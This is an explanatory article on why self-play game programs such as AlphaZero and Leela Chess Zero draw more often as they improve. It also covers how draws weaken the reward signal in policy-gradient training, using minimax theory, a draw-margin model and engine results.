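# Draws in self-play training and how reward design changes them

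## Self-play, zero-sum games and the draw as a middle result

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play both sides of a game, or play against copies of itself, and learn from the results. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Self-play needs no expert games or human teacher. The rules determine who won, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner because both are the same program. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term for training against past versions of the program. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by self-play in the 1990s, and later systems used it to reach superhuman strength at Go and chess. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, which play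 simple games against themselves in text.

In Go, as these programs play it, every game has a winner. Chess, checkers and tic-tac-toe also allow draws, which rank between a win and a loss and are common among strong players. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that draws are so common in high-level chess that they compress the rating scale. A program's designers choose the reward for a draw, usually 0, and their choice affects what the program learns.

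### Returns, policies and the minimax value

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the condition as R₁(a) = −R₂(a) for every combination a of the two players' actions. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. In Murphy's version, each prisoner gets −1 if both stay silent and −3 if both betray each other, so the total depends on what they do.

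The return is the number a player receives for a finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. In tic-tac-toe, the two players' returns are therefore (+1, −1), (0, 0) or (−1, +1). Moves before the end usually receive no reward of their own.

A policy is a rule for choosing moves that assigns a probability to each possible move, given what the player can see. The simplest policy for tic-tac-toe gives every empty square the same chance, which is 1/9 each for the first X and 1/8 each for the first O. Once both players have a policy, each has an expected return, which is the player's average return over all the games those two policies could produce.

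The minimax value is the result of a game when both players play perfectly. Let U(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected return when the first player uses policy π₁ and the second uses π₂. Then

value = max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of U(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of U(π₁, π₂)].

The expression with the maximum outside is the best result the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The one with the minimum outside is the lowest result the second player can hold the first to. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are equal for games in which the players simultaneously make one choice each. Murphy notes that they are also equal for zero-sum games of finite length, such as chess and Go.

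In a game of perfect information, where the players move in turn and both see the whole position, working backwards from finished games gives the value of each position. A position's value is the largest value among the positions that a move can reach if it is the first player's turn, and the smallest if it is the second player's.

Number the squares of the tic-tac-toe board 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. Suppose X has taken corner 1, O the centre 5, and X the opposite corner 9, with O to move. If O takes a corner, say 3, O threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7. X has to block at 7, which creates two threats, 1-4-7 and 7-8-9. O can block only one of them, so X wins and the result is +1 for X. If O takes an edge instead, say 2, every later move is a forced block: X 8, O 7, X 3, O 6, X 4. The board is then full and neither player has a line, so the result is 0. O chooses the move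 with the smaller result, so the position has the value 0.

Carrying the same calculation back to the empty board gives tic-tac-toe a value of 0. Connect Four has a value of +1, because the first player can force a win. Nobody has computed the value of chess, though researchers believe it is 0.

### Two forms of the self-play loop

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It combines a neural network with a tree search. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that chess programs have long paired a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which assigns a number to a position. Classical minimax search tries all moves as far ahead as it can, whereas AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising continuations and averages their values.

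1. The network takes a position and puts out a probability p for each move and a single number v, an estimate of the expected result.
2. Before each move the program simulates many continuations. The simulations favour moves that the search has visited seldom, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high values so far.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations passed through each candidate. It does this for both sides until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
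4. Training adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z, and p comes closer to the search's own distribution over moves, π.
5. The next games use the adjusted network, which makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better choices to imitate.

Silver and colleagues combine the two goals of step 4 in one quantity for the training to minimise:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term measures the error in the predicted result, the middle term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

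AlphaGo Zero, the earlier program for Go, estimated the probability of winning. That probability determines the expected result only if there are no draws, in which case the expected result is twice the probability minus one. To account for draws, AlphaZero estimates the expected result directly, as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. A value v of 0 can therefore stand for a position that is certain to be drawn or for one that either side is equally likely to win.

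The policy-gradient form of self-play can do without a search. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, use it to train language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game. One model plays both seats, with an instruction about which seat it occupies, and writes out some reasoning before each move. After the game, the training changes the model's parameters in the direction

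R_X · (sum over X's moves of ∇ log π(move)) + R_O · (sum over O's moves of ∇ log π(move)),

where ∇ log π(move) is the direction that makes a move more probable and R_X and R_O are the two returns. If X won, R_X is +1 and R_O is −1, so the moves X made become more likely in the positions where X made them and O's moves become less likely. Over many games, moves that tend to lead to better returns gain probability at the expense of the rest.

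After a draw, AlphaZero trains its network to predict 0 for the positions in that game, just as it trains on the results of wins and losses, and these predictions guide later searches. In the basic policy-gradient formula, a draw gives both players a return of 0, so the game doesn't change the policy. But working systems first subtract an expected return, so a draw can still change the policy when that expected return isn't 0.

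### A zero average does not mean draws

In a zero-sum game, the two players' returns add up to zero however well they play. The return averaged over both sides is therefore zero for every policy, so a training log of that average contains no information about draws or progress. Maximising it would not improve the policy either. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models on automatically generated games, notes that the average over both seats is "identically zero" and for this reason defines the training objective separately for each seat. The update treats each seat in turn as the learner and holds the opponent's moves fixed.

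The mean return for one seat measures how much more often that player wins than loses, but it doesn't measure the draw rate. Let w be the share of games the first player wins and l the share the second player wins. The first player's mean return is w − l, the second player's is l − w, and the draw rate is 1 − (w + l).

Games in which each side's mean result is zero can have very different draw rates. In a fair coin toss for a stake of 1, each side wins half the time and there are no draws. In tic-tac-toe with perfect play, every game is a draw. Rock-paper-scissors lies between them. Its minimax value is 0, which each player can guarantee by choosing among the three gestures with equal probability, and a third of the rounds are then ties.

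When both players move at random in tic-tac-toe, their average results are unequal. The US National Security Agency's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018) calculates the draw rate by letting the players fill the whole board in random order, which they can do in 9! ways. The game is a draw if the four O's form one of three patterns, which have 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 placements once rotations and reflections are counted. Each placement can arise in 4! × 5! orders, so the draw rate is 16 × 4! × 5! / 9! = 8/63, or about 12.7%. In an exhaustive enumeration from a notebook at Williams College, the first player wins 737/1,260 of games, or about 58.5%, and the second wins 121/420, or about 28.8%.

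| Game and players | First player wins | Draws | Second player wins | Mean return, first | Mean return, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin toss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, uniform play | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random play | 58.5% | 12.7% | 28.8% | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Tic-tac-toe, perfect play | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A nonzero mean return does not determine the draw rate. In its 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a mean return of +0.28. The first player in tic-tac-toe has almost the same mean when both players move at random, but AlphaZero's draw rate was nearly six times as high. The draw rate determines the mean only when every game is a draw, in which case both players' means are zero. A high draw rate is therefore a separate property of a game and its players, with its own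 causes.

### Three sources of draws

Some games end in a draw because the players lack the skill to win, or because the winning pattern is so rare that they never complete it. Li and colleagues found that three of their 336 rule variants end in a draw in nearly every game between random players, because random moves seldom produce the pattern that decides the game. Ordinary tic-tac-toe has such draws too. If X opens in a corner and O replies on an edge, X can force a win, but a weak X will often miss it. The board may then fill up without a line, and the result is 0 even though both players made a mistake.

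Other games are drawn because neither player takes risks. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, which draws on a column by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, observes that a tic-tac-toe machine may win more often with reckless play than with safe lines, which tend to end in draws. The reckless move sets a trap but risks a loss. Suppose the safe line always draws, while the risky one wins with probability 0.4, loses with probability 0.3 and otherwise draws. The risky line has an expected return of +0.1, against 0 for the safe one. Two players who both avoid such risks will keep drawing, even though each could have done better against that opponent. The probabilities depend on the opponent, which in self-play is a copy with the same knowledge and is likely to recognise the trap.

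The remaining possibility is that neither side makes a losing mistake. In a game whose minimax value is 0, a player who never errs cannot lose, and two such players always draw. Avoiding losing mistakes takes some skill even in tic-tac-toe. After X opens in a corner, only one of O's eight replies, the centre, avoids a forced loss.

In a solved game, one can partly separate these causes by computing the minimax value after every move. If the value left 0 and later returned, a player missed a forced win. If it stayed at 0, neither player made a losing mistake, but they may still have been timid, because safe moves also keep the value at 0. Identifying timid play requires knowing how the riskier moves would have fared against the same opponent.

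In the negotiation games of Li and colleagues, two players swap goods, and the one whose holdings grew more in value wins. A language model invents these games, and its instructions require that some trades benefit both players, since otherwise rational players would never trade and every game would be a draw. But two players too cautious to accept a good trade would also exchange nothing and each get a return of 0, so the record would not show whether a draw came from the game or from the players.

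## Why stronger play ends in more draws

A finite game without chance or hidden information has one fixed result under perfect play, its minimax value. Chess counts as finite because its rules end games that repeat positions or make no progress. If the minimax value is a draw, a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. Stronger players make fewer mistakes, so they should draw more often. How well this argument applies to a particular game depends on the game's value and on how large a mistake must be to change the result.

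### Games known to be draws

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) distinguishes three kinds of solution to a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the outcome of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution also gives a strategy for each player that secures this outcome from the start, using reasonable computing resources. A strong solution gives the outcome of perfect play from every position that can arise.

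Tic-tac-toe is small enough to solve strongly, and it is a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues published a weak solution of checkers in 2007, showing that it is also a draw. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is Solved* (2013) proves the same for a form of chess on a 5×5 board, and the proof is short enough for a person to check by hand.

Takizawa's weak solution of Othello is the largest of these results. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, far too many to search one by one. Takizawa instead guessed the values of 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares, chosen so that the starting position had to be a draw if every guess was right. Solving about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares, confirmed all the guesses. The work is a single-author preprint. Takizawa says hardware faults could have caused errors, though probably none that would overturn the result, and released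 the programs and raw output so that others can check them.

Nobody has solved chess, but the common view is that correct play leads to a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that all experts expected this, and Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) call it "widely hypothesised" in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, but thinks this may need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

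### How mistakes add up to a win

Under perfect play, a position is won, drawn or lost. A chess player can have an advantage, such as an extra pawn or better-placed pieces, in a position that is still a draw. For example, a player with a king and one pawn against a lone king often cannot win, because the defending king can block the pawn. The draw margin is how large an advantage can grow before it becomes a win under perfect play.

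In chess, White has a small advantage from moving first. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), White scores about 54% to 56% in human games, counting a draw as half a point. If the first-move advantage is smaller than the draw margin, White cannot win unless Black makes mistakes. An inaccurate move by Black increases White's advantage, while one by White reduces it or gives Black the advantage. The game stays a draw until one player's advantage exceeds the margin.

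A simple calculation gives a minimum for the draw rate. Suppose the starting position is a draw and each move has an independent probability p of changing the value of the game. If a game has n moves, counting both players' moves, the probability that none of them changes the value is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article by Tomašev and colleagues on the same experiments, gives a median length of 68 moves for AlphaZero's games of ordinary chess. A chess move includes one turn by each player, so n is about 136. The share of such games with no value-changing mistake is about 25% if p = 1%, 87% if p = 0.1%, and 99% if p = 0.01%. The actual draw rate can be higher, because a player who gets a winning position may also make a mistake and let the opponent draw.

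Human results fit this pattern. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* cites Jeff Sonas's finding that draw rates were below 25% among the lowest-rated players and above 60% among strong grandmasters. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for a move and may consult chess programs, the rate reached 97% in 2019. Part of the increase among humans may come from caution rather than accuracy, since two grandmasters can agree to a draw when it suits them both.

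### A model of the draw margin

The effect of accuracy is easier to see in a model with three quantities. Let x be the first player's advantage at the start, a the draw margin, and s the scale of the errors that both players make during the game. The advantage at the end is x plus a random error, which is as likely to favour one player as the other and is usually of about the size of s. The first player wins if the final advantage is above a and loses if it is below −a. Everything in between is a draw. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal distribution, the probabilities are

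P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/s))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + x)/s))

and the draw rate is 1 − P(win) − P(loss). Stronger play means a smaller s. The table sets the draw margin a to 1.

| Starting advantage x | Error scale s | First player wins | Draws | Second player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 52% | 37% | 11% |
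| 1.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

With x = 0.2, the start is well inside the margin, and the draw rate more than doubles as s falls from 1 to 0.25. The first player's share of the decisive games also rises, from 57% to 83%, because the second player has to make up a larger distance to win and large errors become rare sooner than moderate ones.

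With x = 1.5, the first player has a winning position from the start. Weak players often fail to win from it, but stronger players win more reliably, so the draw rate falls from 30% to 12% as play improves.

In the rows for x = 1.1, the first player again has a winning position from the start, but only just. Draws become more common as s falls from 1 to 0.5, because the second player hardly ever wins any more, and then decline to 27% at s = 0.1. The draw rate can therefore rise with strength even in a game that the first player wins under perfect play. The first player's score is a better guide to the game's value. In this model it always rises with strength if x is larger than a, so a score that falls towards 50% indicates a drawn game.

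The size of the errors matters only relative to the margin, so at x = 0, doubling both a and s leaves the draw rate unchanged. Othello is a draw under perfect play, but its margin is probably narrow because a draw on a full board requires exactly 32 stones each, and losing one more stone than necessary loses the game. Two strong but imperfect players may therefore rarely draw.

The developers of Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero defeated, fit a curve of this kind to the results of the program's games against itself. Stockfish's *WDL model* defines an evaluation of 100 centipawns as the advantage that gives the program a 50% chance of winning in self-play. The formula gives a 50% chance of winning when x equals a, so 100 centipawns correspond to the margin a. The developers estimate a from game results because nobody knows the true margin under perfect play.

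A fit from September 2026 used about 2 million games. According to the developers' notes, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the error scale was 0.199 of the margin and the draw rate from an even position was 98.7%. The formula gives the same draw rate when a = 1, s = 0.199 and x = 0. But only about half of the positions in the data came from drawn games, because the testers choose unbalanced openings.

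Stockfish's documentation predicts that the draw rate from an even evaluation will approach 100% as chess programs improve, but the fitted rates have not risen steadily. In March 2025, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) recorded an error scale of 0.188 and a draw rate of 99.0%, slightly higher than the later figure. The fitted scale reflects both how often the program goes wrong and how well its evaluation predicts results, so a small change between versions is weak evidence about playing strength.

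### AlphaZero at one second and one minute a move

Tomašev and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by varying the thinking time of a single program. They trained AlphaZero separately on ordinary chess and on nine versions with altered rules. Each network started from random parameters and trained for 1 million steps of 4,096 positions each. During the training games, the program ran 800 search simulations before every move and added random noise to the network's move probabilities. It chose the first 30 plies (turns by one player) at random, favouring the moves the search had visited most.

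After training, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 games at one minute a move. It plays nearly the same game every time under the same conditions, so the researchers had to add variety. AlphaZero picked the first 20 plies at random according to the search's visit counts and played its preferred move after that.

In ordinary chess, the share of decisive games fell from about 11.8% at one second to 2.1% at one minute. Tomašev and colleagues published these rates only in a chart, so the numbers here come from a reader's post in *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. They agree with the one comparison of these rates given in the published text. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports 2.4% fewer draws at one second and 0.8% fewer at one minute when stalemate counts as a win. The reader's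 numbers for that variant are 13.94% and 2.9% decisive games. Draws therefore fall from 88.20% to 86.06% of games at one second and from 97.9% to 97.1% at one minute, which are relative reductions of 2.4% and 0.8%.

White's score fell from 51.8% at one second to 50.8% at one minute. Together with the share of decisive games, these scores imply that White won about 7.7% of the games and Black 4.1% at one second. At one minute, White won 18 or 19 of the 1,000 games and Black won two or three. White's share of the decisive games therefore rose from about 65% to almost 90%, as the model predicts for a small starting advantage.

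Solving the model's two equations for these results, with a = 1, gives an error scale of about 0.36 at one second and 0.20 at one minute. The estimated starting advantage is about 0.12 in the one-second games and 0.2 in the one-minute games. It should be the same in both, but the one-minute estimate depends on just two or three Black wins, so the difference may be due to chance.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the starting position in ordinary chess might be a draw. They suggest the same for the altered versions, all of which also had more draws with longer thinking. The fall in White's score supports this for ordinary chess, because better play should have made a winning advantage more visible. The experiment cannot prove it, because one minute of search by AlphaZero is far from perfect play, and White could have a win that the program never finds.

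The random openings also complicate the comparison, because a poor move in the first 20 plies can decide a game that the program would otherwise have drawn. The program picks these opening moves using visit counts, which change with longer searches, so the decline in decisive games may come partly from sounder openings and partly from better play afterwards.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, shows the same dependence on accuracy. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the program's strong networks give the starting position a draw probability of about 58%. The networks learn this estimate from training games, some of which contain deliberately induced blunders. The developers added a setting that adjusts the estimate to the players' strength, and for accurate players it raises the probability of a draw and lowers the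 probabilities of a win and a loss. They also report that White's winning chances from the normal start are "too slim between strong modern engines" for a format in which White has to win.

### Mistakes measured against perfect play

A drop in decisive games is only indirect evidence of fewer mistakes. In endgames, researchers can count mistakes directly because tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with the tablebases in nine kinds of endgames with three or four pieces, including the kings. They tested all of the about 20.7 million positions in which the player to move had a win or a draw and a wrong move could change the result.

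A mistake in this study is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that wins slowly counts as correct. Haque and colleagues used one network from early in training, after 60 updates from random play, and one from much later. On the scale of the project's self-play ratings, the early network had 1,717 points and the late one 3,062. Each network chose moves on its own and then with 400 search simulations. Adding up the nine kinds of endings gives these totals:

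| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Late | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training and search each greatly reduced mistakes. With both, the program made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none in the endings with three pieces. The remaining mistakes came mostly from positions where a move's consequences lie beyond the reach of a short search. In one example, two king moves win and a third only draws. The late network ranked the drawing move first, and the search still chose it after 1,600 simulations, but switched to a winning move at about 12,000. A longer search can remove mistakes without more training, as it apparently did in the AlphaZero games.

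A mistake in a drawn position gives the opponent a won position, while a mistake in a won position usually turns the game back into a draw. Better play prevents both kinds of mistake, so it also removes the draws that come from missed wins. But in a game that starts as a draw, a won position can arise only after a mistake in a drawn one. If players stop making mistakes in drawn positions, no won positions arise and every game ends in a draw.

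Haque and colleagues found that Leela was more accurate in drawn positions than in won ones in many of the endings. The main exception was queen against rook, where only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws and the late network, without search, made mistakes in about 2% of them. These rates weight every position equally, but real games reach some positions far more often than others and are mostly played with many more pieces on the board, so the rates don't directly apply to whole games.

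### Games without a tendency to draw

Go normally has no draws at any level of play. Black moves first, and White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation. The komi usually includes a half point (7.5, for example), so the two totals cannot be equal. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) contrasts this with chess, which has three possible outcomes. In the model, Go has a draw margin of a = 0, so the probabilities of a win and a loss add up to 1 for every s. If the komi were a whole number equal to Black's winning margin under perfect play, a perfectly played game would be a draw, and one would expect strong programs to reach that result more and more often.

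In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains a connection for exactly one of them, so a draw is impossible. The first player must also have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, since an extra stone never does harm in Hex. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. This proof is an ultra-weak solution because it identifies the winner under perfect play without giving the winning moves. As self-play improves at Hex, the first player should win more often, unless the players use a rule that compensates for the first move.

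Connect Four can end in a draw if the board fills up without a line of four. But the first player wins with perfect play, so the game belongs with the rows for x = 1.5 in the table, and draws disappear when the program learns to find the wins it used to miss. The same is true of go-moku (five in a row), where the first player also wins with perfect play.

In games with chance or hidden information, perfect play determines only the average return, not the result of each game. In the three-card poker game that Liu and colleagues used to train language models, the players hold different cards, so every hand has a winner even if both play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, unlike chess, better play can lead to fewer draws. Two copies of a program that always plays rock tie every round, but if they learn to choose at random, they tie only a third of the time.

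### When self-play tends towards draws

In a game without chance or hidden information, self-play tends towards draws if the starting position is a draw under perfect play and training keeps reducing the share of games with a mistake that changes the theoretical result. As that share approaches zero, the draw rate approaches 100%. Checkers and Othello start from drawn positions, and chess very probably does too. Training can fall short, however, because a program can stop improving while it still makes enough of these mistakes to produce decisive games, particularly if a small advantage is enough to win.

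Draws also become more common because both sides improve together. A strong player can still win a theoretically drawn position against a weaker one. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that plays the game perfectly and, among drawn positions, chooses those in which the opponent will have trouble holding the draw. Once it reached a certain kind of drawn position, its opponents almost always made a mistake and lost. In self-play the opponent is equally strong, so such wins become rarer as the program improves.

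The draw rate need not rise steadily toward 100%. In some of Li and colleagues' rule variants, random players almost always draw. As a program learns to complete the winning pattern in these variants, the draw rate falls at first, but it can rise again once the program has also learned to defend. A high draw rate may therefore occur near the beginning of training as well as near the end.

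## What draws do to the learning signal

In a game that is a draw under perfect play, a self-play program that gets close to perfect play has to learn from games that nearly all end in draws. How much this slows learning depends on what information the training uses from each game.

AlphaZero trains on two targets for each position in a finished game, the result z and the search's distribution over moves, π. A chess game of median length supplies about 136 of these distributions, one for each turn, but only one result, which serves as the target for every position. Policy-gradient training without a search uses only the result.

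Draws can also take more computing time than decisive games. In the training run that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes, the program could resign in 80% of its games once its expected score fell to 5% or less. A level game never meets this condition, so it continues until the rules end it or it reaches the limit of 512 plies.

### Baseline and advantage

Most policy-gradient systems do not use the return R directly. They first subtract a baseline b, which is usually an estimate of the return that the player could expect in that game and seat. The difference, R − b, is the advantage, and training changes the parameters in the direction

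(R − b) · (sum over the player's moves of ∇ log π(move)).

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, so the expected return is +0.4. A win then has an advantage of +0.6, a draw −0.4 and a loss −1.4. A draw makes the first player's moves less likely and the second player's moves more likely, because the draw's return of 0 is higher than the second player's expected return of −0.4.

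The baseline must not depend on the moves the player chose. If it doesn't, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own choices is zero:

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇(Σ π(a)) = ∇1 = 0.

The baseline changes how much the updates vary from game to game. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that, in the limit of an unbiased estimate, the long-term average reward is the constant baseline that minimizes this variance.

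The same identity makes the expected update zero if every available action leads to a draw, because every game then has the same return c and the expected update is (c − b) times zero, whatever the baseline b. Updates from single games can still be nonzero. Suppose a draw returns 0, the baseline is +0.1, and a player chooses between two drawing moves, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Let θ set how strongly the policy favours A over B, with π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A game with A changes θ in proportion to −0.1 × 0.3 = −0.03, and a game with B in proportion to −0.1 × (−0.7) = +0.07. The average change is 0.7 × (−0.03) + 0.3 × 0.07 = 0, so the updates only add noise.

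In Li and colleagues' training logs, no advantage was exactly zero, even when all the games in a group had the same return. They point out that this does not prove the training had a signal, for the reason just given. They consider the draw rate and the share of groups with identical returns more informative.

The expected update is zero only if the alternatives also draw. If B loses instead, the expected change in θ is 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.21, and A becomes more likely. Once the player chooses A 99% of the time, the expected change falls to 0.99 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, because the player has almost stopped choosing B.

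### Variance and entropy of the result

One measure of the signal is the variance of the return. Let W and L be the shares of games that a player wins and loses. The return squared is 1 for a decisive game and 0 for a draw, so its average is W + L, and the variance is

Var(R) = (W + L) − (W − L)².

The variance limits how large the expected update can be. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which studies language models in social interactions, proves the bound

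‖∇J‖ ≤ G · √Var(R),

where J is the expected return and G is the largest possible size of ∇ log π for a whole game. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a similar bound for language models that learn from a reward model's scores.

A balanced game without draws has a variance of 1. In AlphaZero's chess games at one second a move, W + L is about 0.118 and W − L is 0.036, so the variance is about 0.12. At one minute a move, W + L is 0.021 and W − L is 0.016, so the variance is about 0.02. The bound depends on the square root of the variance, so it falls less steeply, from G in the balanced game to 0.34G at one second a move and 0.14G at one minute.

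The other measure is entropy, the average amount of information in the result. With D as the draw rate, it is

H = −(W log₂ W + D log₂ D + L log₂ L)

bits per game. It is largest when the three results are equally likely, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| Games | Draw rate | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no draws | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Three equally likely results | 33% | 0.67 | 1.58 |
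| Draw-margin model, x = 0.2, s = 1 | 46% | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| Draw-margin model, x = 0.2, s = 0.25 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| AlphaZero, one second a move | 88% | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| AlphaZero, one minute a move | 98% | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| First player always wins | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The two measures give different results at moderate draw rates. With 46% draws, the variance is about half that of a balanced game without draws, but the entropy is higher. Variance is the better guide for policy-gradient training, which uses only the return. Entropy suits a network that predicts win, draw and loss probabilities separately. Both measures become small when nearly every game is a draw or when the first player nearly always wins, so a game without draws can have the same problem.

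High variance or entropy doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. A fair coin toss has a variance of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit, but no policy can do better than chance. In chess, differences between moves show up mainly in decisive games. Collecting 100 decisive games takes about 850 games at the one-second rate and about 4,800 at the one-minute rate.

AlphaZero played these one-minute games after training. Training games are more random and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues report that White scored 54.1% in self-play at the end of training, so W − L was 0.082. At least 8.2% of those games were therefore decisive, and the variance was at least 0.075. The one-minute games thus understate the signal left in training.

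### Draws at the start of training

Weak players can also draw most of their games because they don't know how to finish them. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses a small game with two kings on a chessboard, in which perfect play from any starting position produces a winner. The game still needs a rule that declares a draw after a certain number of moves, partly because a weak player may never find the win.

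The draw-margin model leaves out these early draws. It counts every final advantage above the margin as a win, so it predicts fewer and fewer draws as the error scale s grows. In real chess, a player with an extra queen still has to find checkmate, which random moves rarely produce. But random play does not lead to draws in every kind of game. Li and colleagues found that the basic version was decisive at least 90% of the time in 26 of their 29 game families, although they had screened out games that always ended in draws.

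Papers on AlphaZero-style chess training seldom report the draw rate of the first games, so the evidence about it is mostly indirect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hu, Liu and Yilmaz, 2025) includes parts of the log from a small chess program that started with random parameters. Its first game ended in a draw after about 150 plies, with both queens and all four rooks still on the board. In the training that followed, the error in the predicted result fell to 0.0, while the error in the move probabilities was still 0.53. The error in the predicted result rose again after later games that had a winner.

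The likely explanation is that a network can predict draws perfectly by outputting 0 for every position, which requires no knowledge of chess. It only has to tell positions apart when some games have winners. The log illustrates this mechanism, but it is not enough to estimate how often early games are drawn, because it covers very few games and the network could represent only 42 moves.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) describes a larger project in which a program was slow to learn how to finish games. The AlphaZero-style program trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors. An earlier version searched the late parts of very long games less deeply and left them out of the main training data, so that noisy positions from long endings would not dominate the data. The program then often failed to convert winning positions before the move limit. In the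 worst period, 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36% to 38% of the positions added to the training data had targets from those games.

Braun did not count games that reached the limit as draws. Doing so would have given many winning positions a value of 0. The program instead used a search estimate, which at first came from a shallow search of the preceding position. Poor estimates made the program worse at finishing games, so more games reached the limit. Braun later added a full search of the final position and put the late positions back into the training data. The program recovered, but other settings changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much each correction helped.

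Search estimates are also less reliable early in training. Braun let some games continue past the limit and compared the estimates with the results using the Brier score, which measures squared error in predicted probabilities, so lower is better. At an early checkpoint, the search scored 0.444 and a simple piece count scored 0.491. At a later checkpoint, the search scored 0.193 and the piece count scored 0.388.

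A shortage of decisive games at the start slows learning but does not necessarily stop it. AlphaZero and Braun's final program both became strong from a random start, and Braun's took 2.5 days and 3.25 million games. The search helps because it applies the rules directly, so when it reaches a checkmate, it uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. The program can therefore find wins a few moves away, learn to value the positions before them, and work backwards from there.

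### Xiangqi test games that all ended in draws

Hu and colleagues also trained a program for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They lacked the computing power to start from random play, so they first trained the network to imitate moves from 141,484 recorded games, about a third of which were draws. They then ran three rounds of self-play, with five test games after each round, and all 15 test games were draws.

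Five games are too few to establish a high draw rate. If the games are independent and the true draw rate is D, the probability of five draws in a row is D⁵, which is 33% for D = 0.8 and 5% for D = 0.55. Fifteen draws over the three rounds would be stronger evidence, but the program changed between rounds. The games also may not have been independent, since a program that always picks its highest-rated move can repeat the same game.

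Some of the self-play games were won or lost. The average reward rose from −0.20 in the first round to +0.40 in the third, and it would have stayed at 0 if every game had been a draw. Hu and colleagues interpret the rise as improvement, but if the average is for one side, it may only show that this side began to win more often. They also describe the final program as below expert level and lacking long-term planning. Its draws may therefore come from an inability to finish games, and they are not evidence of near-perfect play.

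### What a program can learn from a drawn game

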